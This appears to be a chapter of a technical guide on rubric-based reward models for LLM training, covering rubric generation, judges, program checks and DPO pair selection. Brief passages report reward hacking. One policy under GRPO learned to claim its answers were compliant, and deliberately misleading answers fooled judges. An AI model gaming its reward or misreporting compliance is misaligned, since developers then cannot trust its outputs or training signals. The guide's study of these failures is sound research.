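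### Deriving criteria from a good and a bad answer

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the model that writes the rubric two answers and tell it which is better. In their example, a user wants the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in the negative. The better answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the worse one is "I did not hear from you". The model writes a hard rule that the answer must negate the sentence, and two principles, that the answer should preserve the original meaning while negating it and that it should keep the grammatical structure. The worse answer is also a negative sentence, so it is mainly the principles that distinguish the two.

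The same model then judges the pair using the new rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. They train one 8-billion-parameter model to write the surviving rubrics from the prompt alone, and another to compare two answers using the rubric. Together these models, called Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% on ten sets of test pairs, 8.4 points above the best 7-billion-parameter judge in the comparison. Without this training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% when it wrote its own rubrics and judged with them.

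### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can miss faults that appear only after the policy has started to change. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, therefore adds criteria throughout reinforcement learning. At each step, the current policy and a control model each write eight answers to a prompt. The control model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, one from each source, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. About eight remain after it removes duplicates. The judge scores the current policy's answers on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the policy. No one labels the pairs, so o3-mini decides which differences count as improvements.

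Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric on the same general-purpose prompts:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Same, corrected for length (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
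| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (starting model as control) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (previous policy as control) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers helped more than criteria drawn from single answers, but the gains were much smaller after correction for length. Human-written rubrics alone raised the raw win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-corrected rate, so much of the apparent improvement came with longer answers. Criteria from pairs raised the corrected rate by two to three points.

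Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a proof. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the policy update that the full list would produce and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the update from the incomplete rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

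Every true criterion added to the rubric lowers this limit on the error, but the proof doesn't consider false criteria, which add errors of their own. In the carbon dioxide example, Rezaei and colleagues treat the statement "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a strength that the rubric fails to reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion copied from that answer would reward a mistake.

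In a DPO pipeline, the natural time to add criteria is between rounds, before the judge scores a new batch, so that it scores all candidates for a prompt against the same rubric.

### Training the generator together with the judge

Liu and colleagues trained their rubric generator and their judge separately, so neither could adapt to the other. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start with a generator and a judge trained on OpenRubrics data, then train them in turns. This produces Rubric-ARM, the pairwise judge that miscounted the p's in the college example. In the judge's turn, the generator stays fixed, and the judge gets a reward when its verdict matches the preference label, plus a smaller one for addressing every criterion. In the generator's turn, the judge stays fixed, and the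 generator gets a reward of 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer using its rubric and 0 otherwise.

This raised average accuracy on the ten sets of test pairs from 70.1% to 74.8%. Training the judge first worked better than the opposite order, which reached only 72.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the generator's reward. While the judge is unreliable, a good rubric can receive no reward and a poor one can receive a reward by luck.

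*RUBRIC-ARROW* adapts the alternating method to a judge that scores each answer alone, which is harder for an untrained judge than comparing two answers. With the same two commercial models writing the rubrics and judging, prompted pairwise judging averaged 71.3% and prompted pointwise judging averaged 42.1%. One reason for the gap is that yes/no verdicts often give two different answers the same total. *RUBRIC-ARROW* therefore replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false", which makes exact ties rare.

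The training signal still comes only from preferences between pairs. In the judge's turn, the judge scores each answer $n$ times. Each score of the preferred answer earns a reward if it exceeds the *average* score of the other answer, and each score of the other answer earns one if it falls below the preferred answer's average. If the scores vary around their means with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the preferred answer's mean is higher by $\Delta$, the chance of a reward is

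$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of one standard deviation, this is 76% with a single score per answer and 81% with four. In the generator's turn, a rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to rank the pair correctly, minus a penalty for length and repetition. The trained system outperformed strong earlier ones by 3.0%.

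Most of the improvement from the alternating training may be in the judge rather than the rubrics. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), Rubric-ARM's judge did better without its rubrics than with them, scoring 85.5% against 79.4% on RewardBench and 62.0% against 60.8% on its successor.

### What criteria drawn from answers can miss

Liu and Wang object to deriving criteria from observed answers. Comparing two answers highlights their differences, so the resulting criteria can miss a requirement that both answers meet or both break. A rubric generator trained on such criteria may continue to miss these requirements even when it later sees only the instruction.

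Omitting a criterion that every candidate passes, or every candidate fails, doesn't change how the current answers rank. It can do harm when the same rubric scores new answers, as it does in later rounds and throughout GRPO. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that an answer can break a requirement missing from the rubric without losing any reward. A policy may meet a requirement perfectly at first and stop meeting it once nothing rewards it. On-policy candidates add to the risk because they all come from one model and tend to share its faults.

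QUBRIC partly solves this problem. Its prompt also contrasts a stronger answer with a weaker one, but it tells the model to treat anything the two answers share as probably essential and to extract every explicit constraint from the user's request. The rubric can then include requirements that both answers meet, as well as explicit requirements that both break. It can still miss an unstated requirement that both break, and it may include a criterion that only reflects a habit the two answers share.

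A rubric can go wrong when the prompt is missing information. For example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. Answer A asks for the rate, and answer B assumes 3% and calculates a total. Rubric-ARM's generator wrote a hard rule to multiply the "annual amount" by the number of years, although the user never mentioned an annual amount, and its judge preferred B every time. Liu and Wang's rubric accepted either a question or a stated assumption, provided that any calculation was correct. B's total of $336,960.71 should have been $291,271.50, so A won. If B's arithmetic had been right, both answers would have passed all of Liu and Wang's hard rules, even though the experts' rubric discouraged a calculation based on a guessed rate.

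Liu and Wang compared the methods more broadly by measuring how well each method's rubrics matched the experts' on 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts from RubricBench. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The last column gives average accuracy on the eleven sets of test pairs, which differ from the ten used for Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM above.

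| Rubric generator | F1, chat | F1, instruction following | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM (from contrasts) | 22.8 | 32.2 | 63.9 |
| Rubric-ARM (from contrasts, then trained with the judge) | 23.6 | 34.9 | 66.3 |
| Liu and Wang, by imitation | 32.1 | 46.3 | 68.1 |
| Liu and Wang, then trained for accuracy | 27.0 | 38.1 | 69.1 |

The generators that worked from the instruction agreed more closely with the experts. The systems also differ in their base models and teachers, so the source of the criteria may not explain the whole gap. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same judge and differ only in the final stage of training. That stage raised accuracy by one point and lowered agreement with experts by five to eight points.

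### Why training for accuracy favours vague criteria

In that final stage, a rubric earned a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored strictly higher and 0 if the order was wrong or the scores tied. Hard rules produce many ties because two answers often pass the same ones, as happened in about 41% of Liu and Wang's test pairs. A principle scored from 0 to 100 nearly always separates such answers. Even if it favors the right answer only half the time, it raises the expected reward for these pairs from zero to one half. Training therefore rewards the generator for adding principles whether or not they measure anything the user needs.

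The share of hard rules fell from 48.2% to 37.8% on chat prompts and from 66.1% to 52.5% on instruction-following prompts. Ties fell from 3.5% to 0.9% of chat pairs and from 4.1% to 1.4% of instruction-following pairs. Ties were rare even before the change because most rubrics already contained a principle, so they may not explain the whole shift away from hard rules. The lost criteria included plain requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The new criteria more often used general words such as "accurately", "practical" and "organized".

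Principles were also less reliable than hard rules. The retrained system was right on 77.1% of the instruction-following pairs decided by hard rules and 46.5% of those decided by principles. The gain from fewer ties and the loss from less reliable decisions roughly cancelled out, so accuracy on RubricBench barely changed. A reward of one half for a tie would remove the incentive to break ties at random.

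The loss of agreement did not clearly harm the policies. When Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO, its benchmark average rose from 53.9 to 57.9 with the imitation-trained generator and to 57.4 with the retrained one. With GRPO, the retrained generator did slightly better, at 57.4 against 56.6. Each figure comes from a single training run, so neither difference between the generators is good evidence that one is better.

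### Revising a rubric with synthetic answers

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed criterion by its effect on answers written for that test. Unnecessary criteria can reverse a ranking. If a rubric for a question about Australia's capital has one criterion for naming Canberra and two for style, a stylish wrong answer scores 2/3 and a plain correct one scores 1/3.

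One method starts with an empty rubric and has a language model propose criteria one at a time. For each proposed criterion, a model writes an answer that meets it and every criterion already in the rubric, then edits that answer as little as possible to break only the new criterion. Another model compares the two versions. If that model finds the edited version no worse, the method discards the criterion.

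This test alone is too lenient, because the edit may simply damage a good answer. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing the steps leaves a bare "Answer: (C)", which looks worse, so the criterion appears useful. Yang and colleagues therefore add a test in the opposite direction. A model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, here a one-step explanation that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. It then edits that answer to include two steps. The edit doesn't improve the answer, so they reject the criterion. A criterion enters the rubric only if meeting it improves the answer in both tests. The model can also propose splitting a broad criterion into narrower ones, which must pass the same tests.

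To choose between two versions of a rubric, comparing answers written to satisfy each version works better than comparing the rubrics' wording. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and had models pick the better version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in 72%, 40% and 38% of cases when it compared the rubrics, and in 84%, 91% and 73% when it compared the answers. The 40% and 38% are below chance, perhaps because an extra requirement makes a rubric look more thorough. Comparing answers requires four answers and several checks per criterion, and any bias in the comparing model, such as a preference for long answers, can pass into the rubric.

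### Testing a rubric before use

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested a Qwen3-8B judge on 300 hard pairs. The judge was right on 61.0% without a rubric, 62.4% with a randomly chosen one, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly and 49.3% with rubrics it rated poorly. GPT-5's ratings depended partly on how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the other, so a developer without preference labels could not expect the full gain. The following checks, run on a sample of prompts, catch most of the problems described above.

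1. Read each criterion beside the instruction, before looking at any answers. Remove criteria that the user neither stated nor implied, split those that test two things, and add missing requirements.
2. Have an expert write rubrics for some of the same prompts, and look first for expert criteria that the generator missed. Then score the same answers with both rubrics and compare the rankings, as in *Rubricon* (2026). Rubrics with different wording may still rank answers alike.
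3. Run the judge on pairs from the audit set with and without the rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara measure how far each rubric moves the judge's probability towards the correct label. If the rubrics lower accuracy overall, repair the generator or judge without them.
4. Write an otherwise good answer that breaks one essential requirement, and confirm that its score drops. Define a violation in advance. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), the measured failure rate of generated rubrics ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% depending on how the test verified violations, with the same answers and judge scores throughout.
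5. Count how many pairs tie and how many the principles decide alone, and check a sample of the latter by hand. Keep any criterion that the instruction requires, even if every current candidate meets it.

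## Scoring candidates with judges and verifiers

Once a prompt has a rubric, every candidate needs a verdict on every criterion. Programs can check some criteria exactly, and the rest need a judge to read the candidate. The developer also has to decide whether the judge sees one candidate at a time or several, how to combine its verdicts into a score, and how many times to repeat each judgment.

### Sending each criterion to the right check

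Liu and Wang call a criterion *mechanical* if a program can check it from the text of the answer alone, as with word counts, forbidden terms, capital letters, valid formatting and arithmetic. Relevance and quality of reasoning are *semantic*, so the judge has to read the answer to assess them. A criterion's importance doesn't determine which kind it is. For example, "Recommends a named college that fits" is a hard rule, but it is semantic because a program can't tell from the text alone whether the college fits.

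Programs can also check code and final answers if the developer supplies something to check them against.

| Criterion | Check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 p's, three paragraphs, all lowercase | Short program run on the text | The program counts the wrong thing |
| Valid JSON (a data format) | Parser | An empty but valid file passes |
| Working code | Unit tests | The tests miss a case |
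| Correct final answer | Extract the answer, then compare it with a reference | The extractor supplies the answer itself |
| Same meaning as a reference, in other words | Judge that sees the reference | The judge accepts a near miss |
| Relevant, coherent, useful | Judge | Length and style sway the verdict |

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this kind of routing for a model that answers questions about images. The model that drafts the rubric tags some criteria with a checking function, such as one for times, lists or positions in an image. If a criterion has a tag, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. If it has no tag, a judge reads the answer alongside a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data used to train the judge, 61% of the criteria had a checking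 function.

The program has to check a value that the extractor reports, rather than the extractor's own judgment of whether the criterion is met. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to place a man in a red hat to the left of a bicycle. If the extractor decides that the answer does this and outputs "true", checking that the output equals "true" adds nothing to the extractor's judgment. Yu and colleagues limit this problem by offering the rubric writer only the functions that suit the task.

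They also hide the target so that the extractor can't copy it, and hide the image from both models so that neither can work out the answer itself and credit the policy with it. To test these precautions, they collected 1,000 ordinary answers and wrote 1,000 bad ones, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary answers and how often three of the four kinds of bad answer earned credit.

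| Set-up | Accuracy, ordinary answers (%) | No final answer (%) | Wrong but plausible (%) | Written to fool the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs used, target and image hidden | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No programs | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The four set-ups are about equally accurate on ordinary answers. With 250 answers of each kind, any single gap on the bad answers could be partly due to chance, but all the gaps are in the same direction. These gaps matter more than their size suggests because a policy in training can learn to write whatever bad answers earn credit.

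Using programs doesn't by itself prevent undeserved credit, because the extractor is still a language model that a misleading answer can trick. In the best set-up, answers written to fool the judge still earned undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria with a program and 13.7% of those without. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different criteria.

Large commercial models are also trained with both kinds of check. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on Moonshot AI's open model, describes reinforcement learning that combines verifiable rewards with a rubric reward based on the model's evaluation of its own outputs. The launch post for the model's successor, Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026), covers the architecture and benchmark results but not the judge, and leaves the training details to a technical report.

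### ReVeR, a judge that runs programs

In Liu and Wang's system, ReVeR, the judge decides which criteria need a program. The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, reads the instruction, the rubric written from it and a single answer. It then writes a Python script, usually one that covers all the criteria that need a program. It can run up to three scripts, with a limit of three seconds each, so it can repair one that fails. Repair matters because 29% of the scripts crashed or ran out of time when the larger teacher model wrote the judge's training examples with one attempt per answer. If the judge still lacks evidence that an answer meets a hard rule, it must mark the rule as broken.

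The judge explains its verdict on every criterion, marks each hard rule as met or broken, and gives each principle a whole number from 0 to 100. The total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets and $\bar p$ is its average score on the principles. The second term can't exceed 100/101, or about 0.99, which is why the principles together can't make up for a broken hard rule.

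The judge's scores for the two college answers were as follows:

| Criterion | Type | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a named college that fits | Hard rule | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids "DuPage" and "Dade" | Hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| At least 15 p's (A has 16, B has 13) | Hard rule | 1 | 0 |
| States nothing false about the college | Hard rule | 1 | 1 |
| Coherent as a recommendation | Principle | 10 | 0 |

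A scores $3 + 10/101 = 3.10$ and B scores $2 + 0/101 = 2.00$. Even with a perfect 100 for coherence, B would reach only 2.99. ReVeR preferred A in all six runs.

Rubric-ARM, the pairwise judge that chose B in both orders, gave contradictory reasons, both of them wrong. With A first, its explanation was that only B had enough p's. With B first, its explanation was that neither answer had enough but that B came closer.

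The example also shows two weaknesses in the formula. Both answers earn a point for stating nothing false about the college, because they don't name one. All hard rules also count equally, so an answer that recommended a suitable college but had 14 p's and a coherence score of 5 would get 3.05 and score lower than A, which recommends nothing.

Liu and Wang first tested how well ReVeR's scores pick the best of several candidates. They drew sixteen answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without training it, and kept the one with the highest score. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, this raised accuracy by 9.8 points over a single answer, to 85.1%. Choosing with the benchmark's own checker would have gained 14.6 points, so ReVeR captured about two thirds of the possible gain. The best rival judge captured 41%. On MulDimIF, which combines several kinds of constraint,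 ReVeR captured 55% and the best rival 30%. ReVeR did better with four candidates than any rival did with sixteen, so a better judge can greatly reduce the number of answers a developer needs to sample.

They then trained the same model with DPO on pairs that each judge had picked from eight candidates. IFEval accuracy is the strict version, which requires an answer to follow every instruction in the prompt, and the Arena-Hard scores are corrected for style.

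| Judge that picked the pairs | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.1 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM (pairwise) | 72.6 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM (pairwise) | 73.9 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| ReVeR | 77.1 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 57.9 |

Most of the gain is in following explicit instructions, and the chat score on Arena-Hard changed by less than two points. ReVeR also judged instruction following more accurately than Rubric-ARM, but chat less accurately. It picked the better answer in 81.4% of pairs built on IFEval, against 70.8% for Rubric-ARM, and in 81.0% of RewardBench's chat pairs, against 89.4% for Rubric-ARM.

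The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the Python interpreter, because ReVeR also differs from the pairwise judges in its base model, its teacher, the source of its rubrics and its scoring of each answer alone. Each policy also comes from a single training run. The gap was wider with GRPO. ReVeR's policy averaged 56.6, while Rubric-ARM's averaged 51.8, which was below the untrained model, after it learned to claim that its answers were compliant.

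### Weighted sums and gates

In a weighted sum, several small successes can offset a serious failure. ReVeR's formula prevents principles from offsetting a broken hard rule, but meeting one hard rule can still offset breaking another. A *gate* is stricter, because it sets the whole score to zero when an answer fails something essential.

Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional ones and multiply the weighted sum by a gate $m$:

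$$\text{reward} = m\sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the answer's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. A second gate removes answers that get stuck in a loop or mix languages.

With a gate on every hard rule, both college answers would score zero because neither recommends a college, and the prompt would yield no pair from them. That keeps the policy from learning to prefer a useless answer, but it also discards the information that one answer's count of p's was correct. Gates discard little data when most candidates meet the essential rules, but when the policy fails most prompts, they discard most of the data and an ordering like ReVeR's is more useful.

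In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) allow program checks to act either as gates or as terms in a sum. In the sum, a judge compares two answers and gives a score from −2 to 2, and each program check adds $\gamma$ if the answer passes and subtracts $\gamma$ if it fails. Passing one more check therefore raises the total by $2\gamma$, while the judge's score can differ by at most 4 between answers. If $\gamma$ is above 2, each check outweighs any difference in the judge's score, as hard rules do in ReVeR. With a smaller $\gamma$, a higher score from the judge can make up for a failed check.

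Graded program checks can cause another problem when their scores bunch together. In a test of reading text from images, a check based on the number of differing characters may give over 0.9 to both an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten, so the two look nearly the same in the total. Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of candidates before adding them up. They stretch the scores to span 0.5 to 1 if every candidate is above a pass mark, and 0 to 0.5 if every candidate is below it, so stretching can't turn a group of failures into successes.

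### One call for the rubric or one per criterion

The judge can read the whole rubric and return a single number, return one verdict per criterion in a single call, or assess each criterion in a separate call. For eight answers and five criteria, the first two options take 8 calls and the third takes 40.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps the verdict on one from influencing the next. It also prevents a common error in which the judge skips a criterion or merges two. A strict output format can guard against that error in a single call. The prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026), which compares two answers, requires a list with exactly one entry per criterion, each marked A, B or tie. ReVeR rejects any output without exactly one valid score per criterion and runs the judge again. Using a single call also lets ReVeR's judge check several mechanical criteria with one script.

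Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compared a single overall score with one call per criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria for each question, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the reports. With separate calls, they weighted critical criteria 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. After one pass through the data with GRPO, the policy trained with separate calls scored 42.8 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, and the policy trained with an overall score got 38.6. But when a different judge model evaluated the same two policies, the first scored 24.2 and the second 30.5. On a benchmark of health questions, the two policies were level. The evidence for separate calls is therefore weak, and this experiment didn't test a single call that returns a verdict on every criterion,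 which would take less compute.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more efficient way to judge each criterion separately. In the standard method, an 8-billion-parameter judge writes yes or no for every criterion. The alternative puts a small linear classifier on top of a frozen judge model, and the classifier outputs the probability that the answer meets the criterion.

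A long answer can contain far more checkable claims than a rubric has criteria. *RLAC* (2025) reduces the number of calls to a checking tool by testing only the claim that seems most likely to be wrong. For each biography the policy writes, a second model, the critic, picks a claim it suspects is wrong, and an outside tool checks that claim against Wikipedia. Biographies that pass become chosen answers, those that fail become rejected ones, and both the policy and the critic train with DPO. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many calls to the tool. The labels are coarser, however. A biography with several errors passes if the critic picks a true claim, so the method needs a critic that improves along with the policy.

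### Scoring alone, in pairs or in a tournament

Pointwise judging takes one call per answer. Comparing every pair of $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, and judges often favour the answer in a particular position, so a careful developer runs each comparison in both orders. A knockout eliminates one answer per match and needs $n-1$ matches to find a winner. For eight candidates this gives:

| Design | Calls | Calls with both orders |
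|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone | 8 | Not needed |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 |
| Knockout | 7 | 14 |
| Every answer against one of the eight | 7 | 14 |
| Best and worst only | 10 | 20 |

The last row suits DPO, which needs both a winner and a loser. Four first-round matches split the eight candidates into four winners and four losers. Three more matches among the winners find the best answer, and three among the losers find the worst.

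These designs need few comparisons, but they rely on a judge that rarely errs. The best of eight candidates must win three matches to win a knockout. If the judge gets each match right 80% of the time, the best answer wins only 51% of knockouts, and at 90% it wins 73%. A single knockout also separates the weaker answers poorly. With one point per win, the champion gets 3, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four 0.

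Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the knockout with a new draw each time, add up the points, and rescale the totals so that the best of the eight gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The table compares policies after one pass through the training data. The pointwise row averages five variants, but its call count applies only to the variants that score the whole rubric at once.

| Reward design | Judge calls per question | Training time (hours) | Deep Research Bench |
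|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |

Comparisons beat pointwise scores here, but the best number of knockouts is unclear. After the first pass, three knockouts scored six points higher than either four knockouts or all pairs. After the second pass, four knockouts scored 55.0 and three scored 47.8, while the best pointwise variant had caught up with all pairs, at 50.7 against 50.6. Each score comes from a single training run, and swings this large are a reason not to read much into any one score.

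The evidence for a general advantage of tournaments is stronger. When a judge not used in training evaluated the first-pass policies, every tournament version scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise variant. The lead was small on the health questions, where the best tournament scored 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best pointwise variant 50.6.

The number of judge calls is a poor predictor of training time. A single knockout tournament uses fewer calls than pointwise scoring, but its training run took five times as long because the judge has to read two long reports per match and each round has to wait for the previous one. Larger groups can reduce the number of calls further. In another version, the judge reads four reports at once and picks two to advance, so eight candidates need only three calls. A single tournament of this kind scored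 48.8 after the first pass and 53.1 after the second.

#### Order and ties

Yang, Chen and colleagues shuffle the candidates, which spreads the effect of position across answers but leaves individual verdicts biased. Jia and colleagues run every benchmark comparison in both orders and record a tie if the two verdicts disagree. This removes verdicts that depend on position but not other mistakes, such as Rubric-ARM's verdict on the college answers, which would pass this test.

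Pointwise scores can't depend on the order of the answers, but they tie more easily. When two answers tied on ReVeR's hard rules, the principles broke the tie in favour of the better answer in 58% to 59% of cases, not much better than chance. The judge used more than 90 different values on the scale, with an average gap of 18.7 points between preferred and rejected answers, but 28% of the principle scores for rejected answers were 80 or above. The label for a pair that differs only on principles is therefore much less reliable than one would expect from the score gap.

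#### Comparing scores across prompts

Tournament points rank candidates only against others for the same prompt. The best of eight terrible answers gets 1, just like the best of eight excellent ones, so the average reward during training can't show whether the policy is improving, as Yang, Chen and colleagues note.

Pointwise scores often aren't comparable across prompts. Answer A to the college question scored 3.10 without recommending a college. On the savings question, where the user had left out the interest rate, ReVeR gave 2.99 to the answer that asked for it, which is full marks because this rubric has only two hard rules. Dividing by the maximum possible score, as Liu and Wang do before they build pairs, gives 0.62 and 1.00 and puts the two answers in a sensible order. Even then, an answer that breaks one rule loses a third of the marks under a rubric with two hard rules and a fifth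 under a rubric with four, so a fixed threshold is stricter for some prompts than for others.

#### Is comparing more accurate?

Jia and colleagues tested the same rubric system with pairwise and pointwise judging. Pairwise judging averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks and pointwise judging 86.1%. Policies trained on pairwise rewards averaged 71.3, compared with 69.4 for pointwise rewards and 68.4 for an ordinary reward model. To avoid comparing all pairs during training, they compared each candidate with one randomly chosen member of its group. If that member is very weak, however, every other answer beats it easily and they all get similar scores.

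Much of the pairwise advantage seems to come from the criteria rather than the comparison itself. In the full system, the judge lists how the two answers differ and writes criteria for those differences. When Jia and colleagues had it write criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 86.2%, about the same as pointwise judging (86.1%). On a set of Chinese preferences, it fell from 82.3% to 75.5%, slightly below pointwise judging (76.2%). As described earlier, criteria fitted to a pair can miss faults that both answers share.

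Pointwise judging with a fixed rubric is a sensible default for building DPO pairs. It needs only eight calls, lets programs check the mechanical criteria, and produces scores that a developer can reuse for other pairs from the same prompt. Comparisons are worth the extra calls for long, open-ended answers that all meet the hard rules. A developer can combine the two methods by scoring every candidate alone and then comparing only those with the closest scores.

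### Judging each answer several times

A judge that samples its reasoning gives slightly different scores each time. Averaging five judgments per answer raised ReVeR's accuracy from 68.1% to 73.5% across eleven sets of test pairs, compared with 71.7% for a single judgment from its much larger teacher model.

The gains varied widely. On JudgeBench's reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 87.2%, but on RM-Bench's chat pairs it rose only from 65.9% to 67.3%. Averaging removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. Suppose every pair had the same true gap $\Delta$ between its answers and all errors were random, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of ranking a pair correctly from $n$ judgments per answer would be

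$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A judge that is right 68.1% of the time with one judgment would then be right about 85% of the time with five. ReVeR reached 73.5%, so many of its errors must recur, or concern pairs too close for five judgments to separate. Some of the real gain also comes from breaking ties, which count as errors in this test.

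Repeated judgments help most with the candidates that end up in a pair. The highest of eight noisy scores tends to belong to a good answer whose score was raised by noise, and the lowest to a poor answer whose score was lowered by it. Judging all eight candidates five times takes 40 runs per prompt. Judging all eight once, then the top two and bottom two four more times, takes 24 runs and corrects the scores that matter most for choosing the pair. Liu and Wang used only two judgments per candidate, or 16 runs per prompt, when they built their DPO pairs.

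Repeating the same judgment is useful only if the judge samples randomly. At temperature zero, which Yang, Chen and colleagues used for their judge, five judgments of the same answer would be nearly identical. Their repeated knockouts provide new information because the opponents and positions change.

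## Turning scores into preference pairs

Once the judge has scored every candidate, the developer has to decide which prompts to keep, which answer to label as chosen and which to label as rejected. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, give a complete rule for this. Their judge scores four answers per prompt from 1 to 10, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The pair enters the training set only if the highest score is above 6 and the gap between the two scores is at least 2. Applied to three prompts with eight candidates each, the rule gives:

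| Scores | Highest | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 9 | 5 | Kept, with 9 chosen and 4 rejected |
| 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 1 | Dropped, gap too small |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 6 | 5 | Dropped, highest score too low |

On safety prompts, the judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and a pair needs a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1, so a 4 and a 3 qualify. Relative to the scale, this is about as strict as the other rule's two-point gap, because it is one point out of a possible four compared with two out of a possible nine. Safety prompts supply only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model.

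If several answers share the highest score, a random draw with a fixed seed picks one as the chosen answer. If several share the lowest, the draw picks up to two as rejected answers, and each is paired with the chosen one. Scores of 4, 4, 7 and 9 give two pairs, with the 9 preferred to each of the 4s. These ties do little harm, because the score gap is the same whichever answers are drawn. If all the candidates tie, the gap is zero and the prompt is dropped.

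### What the filters remove

The minimum top score keeps the policy from learning to imitate bad answers, such as the college answer that didn't name a college. It also drops the prompts the policy handles worst, where it may have the most to learn. The third prompt in the table has the same five-point gap as the first, and Geng and colleagues found that a policy can learn from a clear difference between two mediocre answers. Pan and colleagues' results, however, support the minimum, because improving the chosen answers helped their policies more than widening the gaps did. A developer can often recover a dropped prompt by sampling more candidates, or by taking the chosen answer from a stronger model and using the policy's own bad answer as the rejected one.

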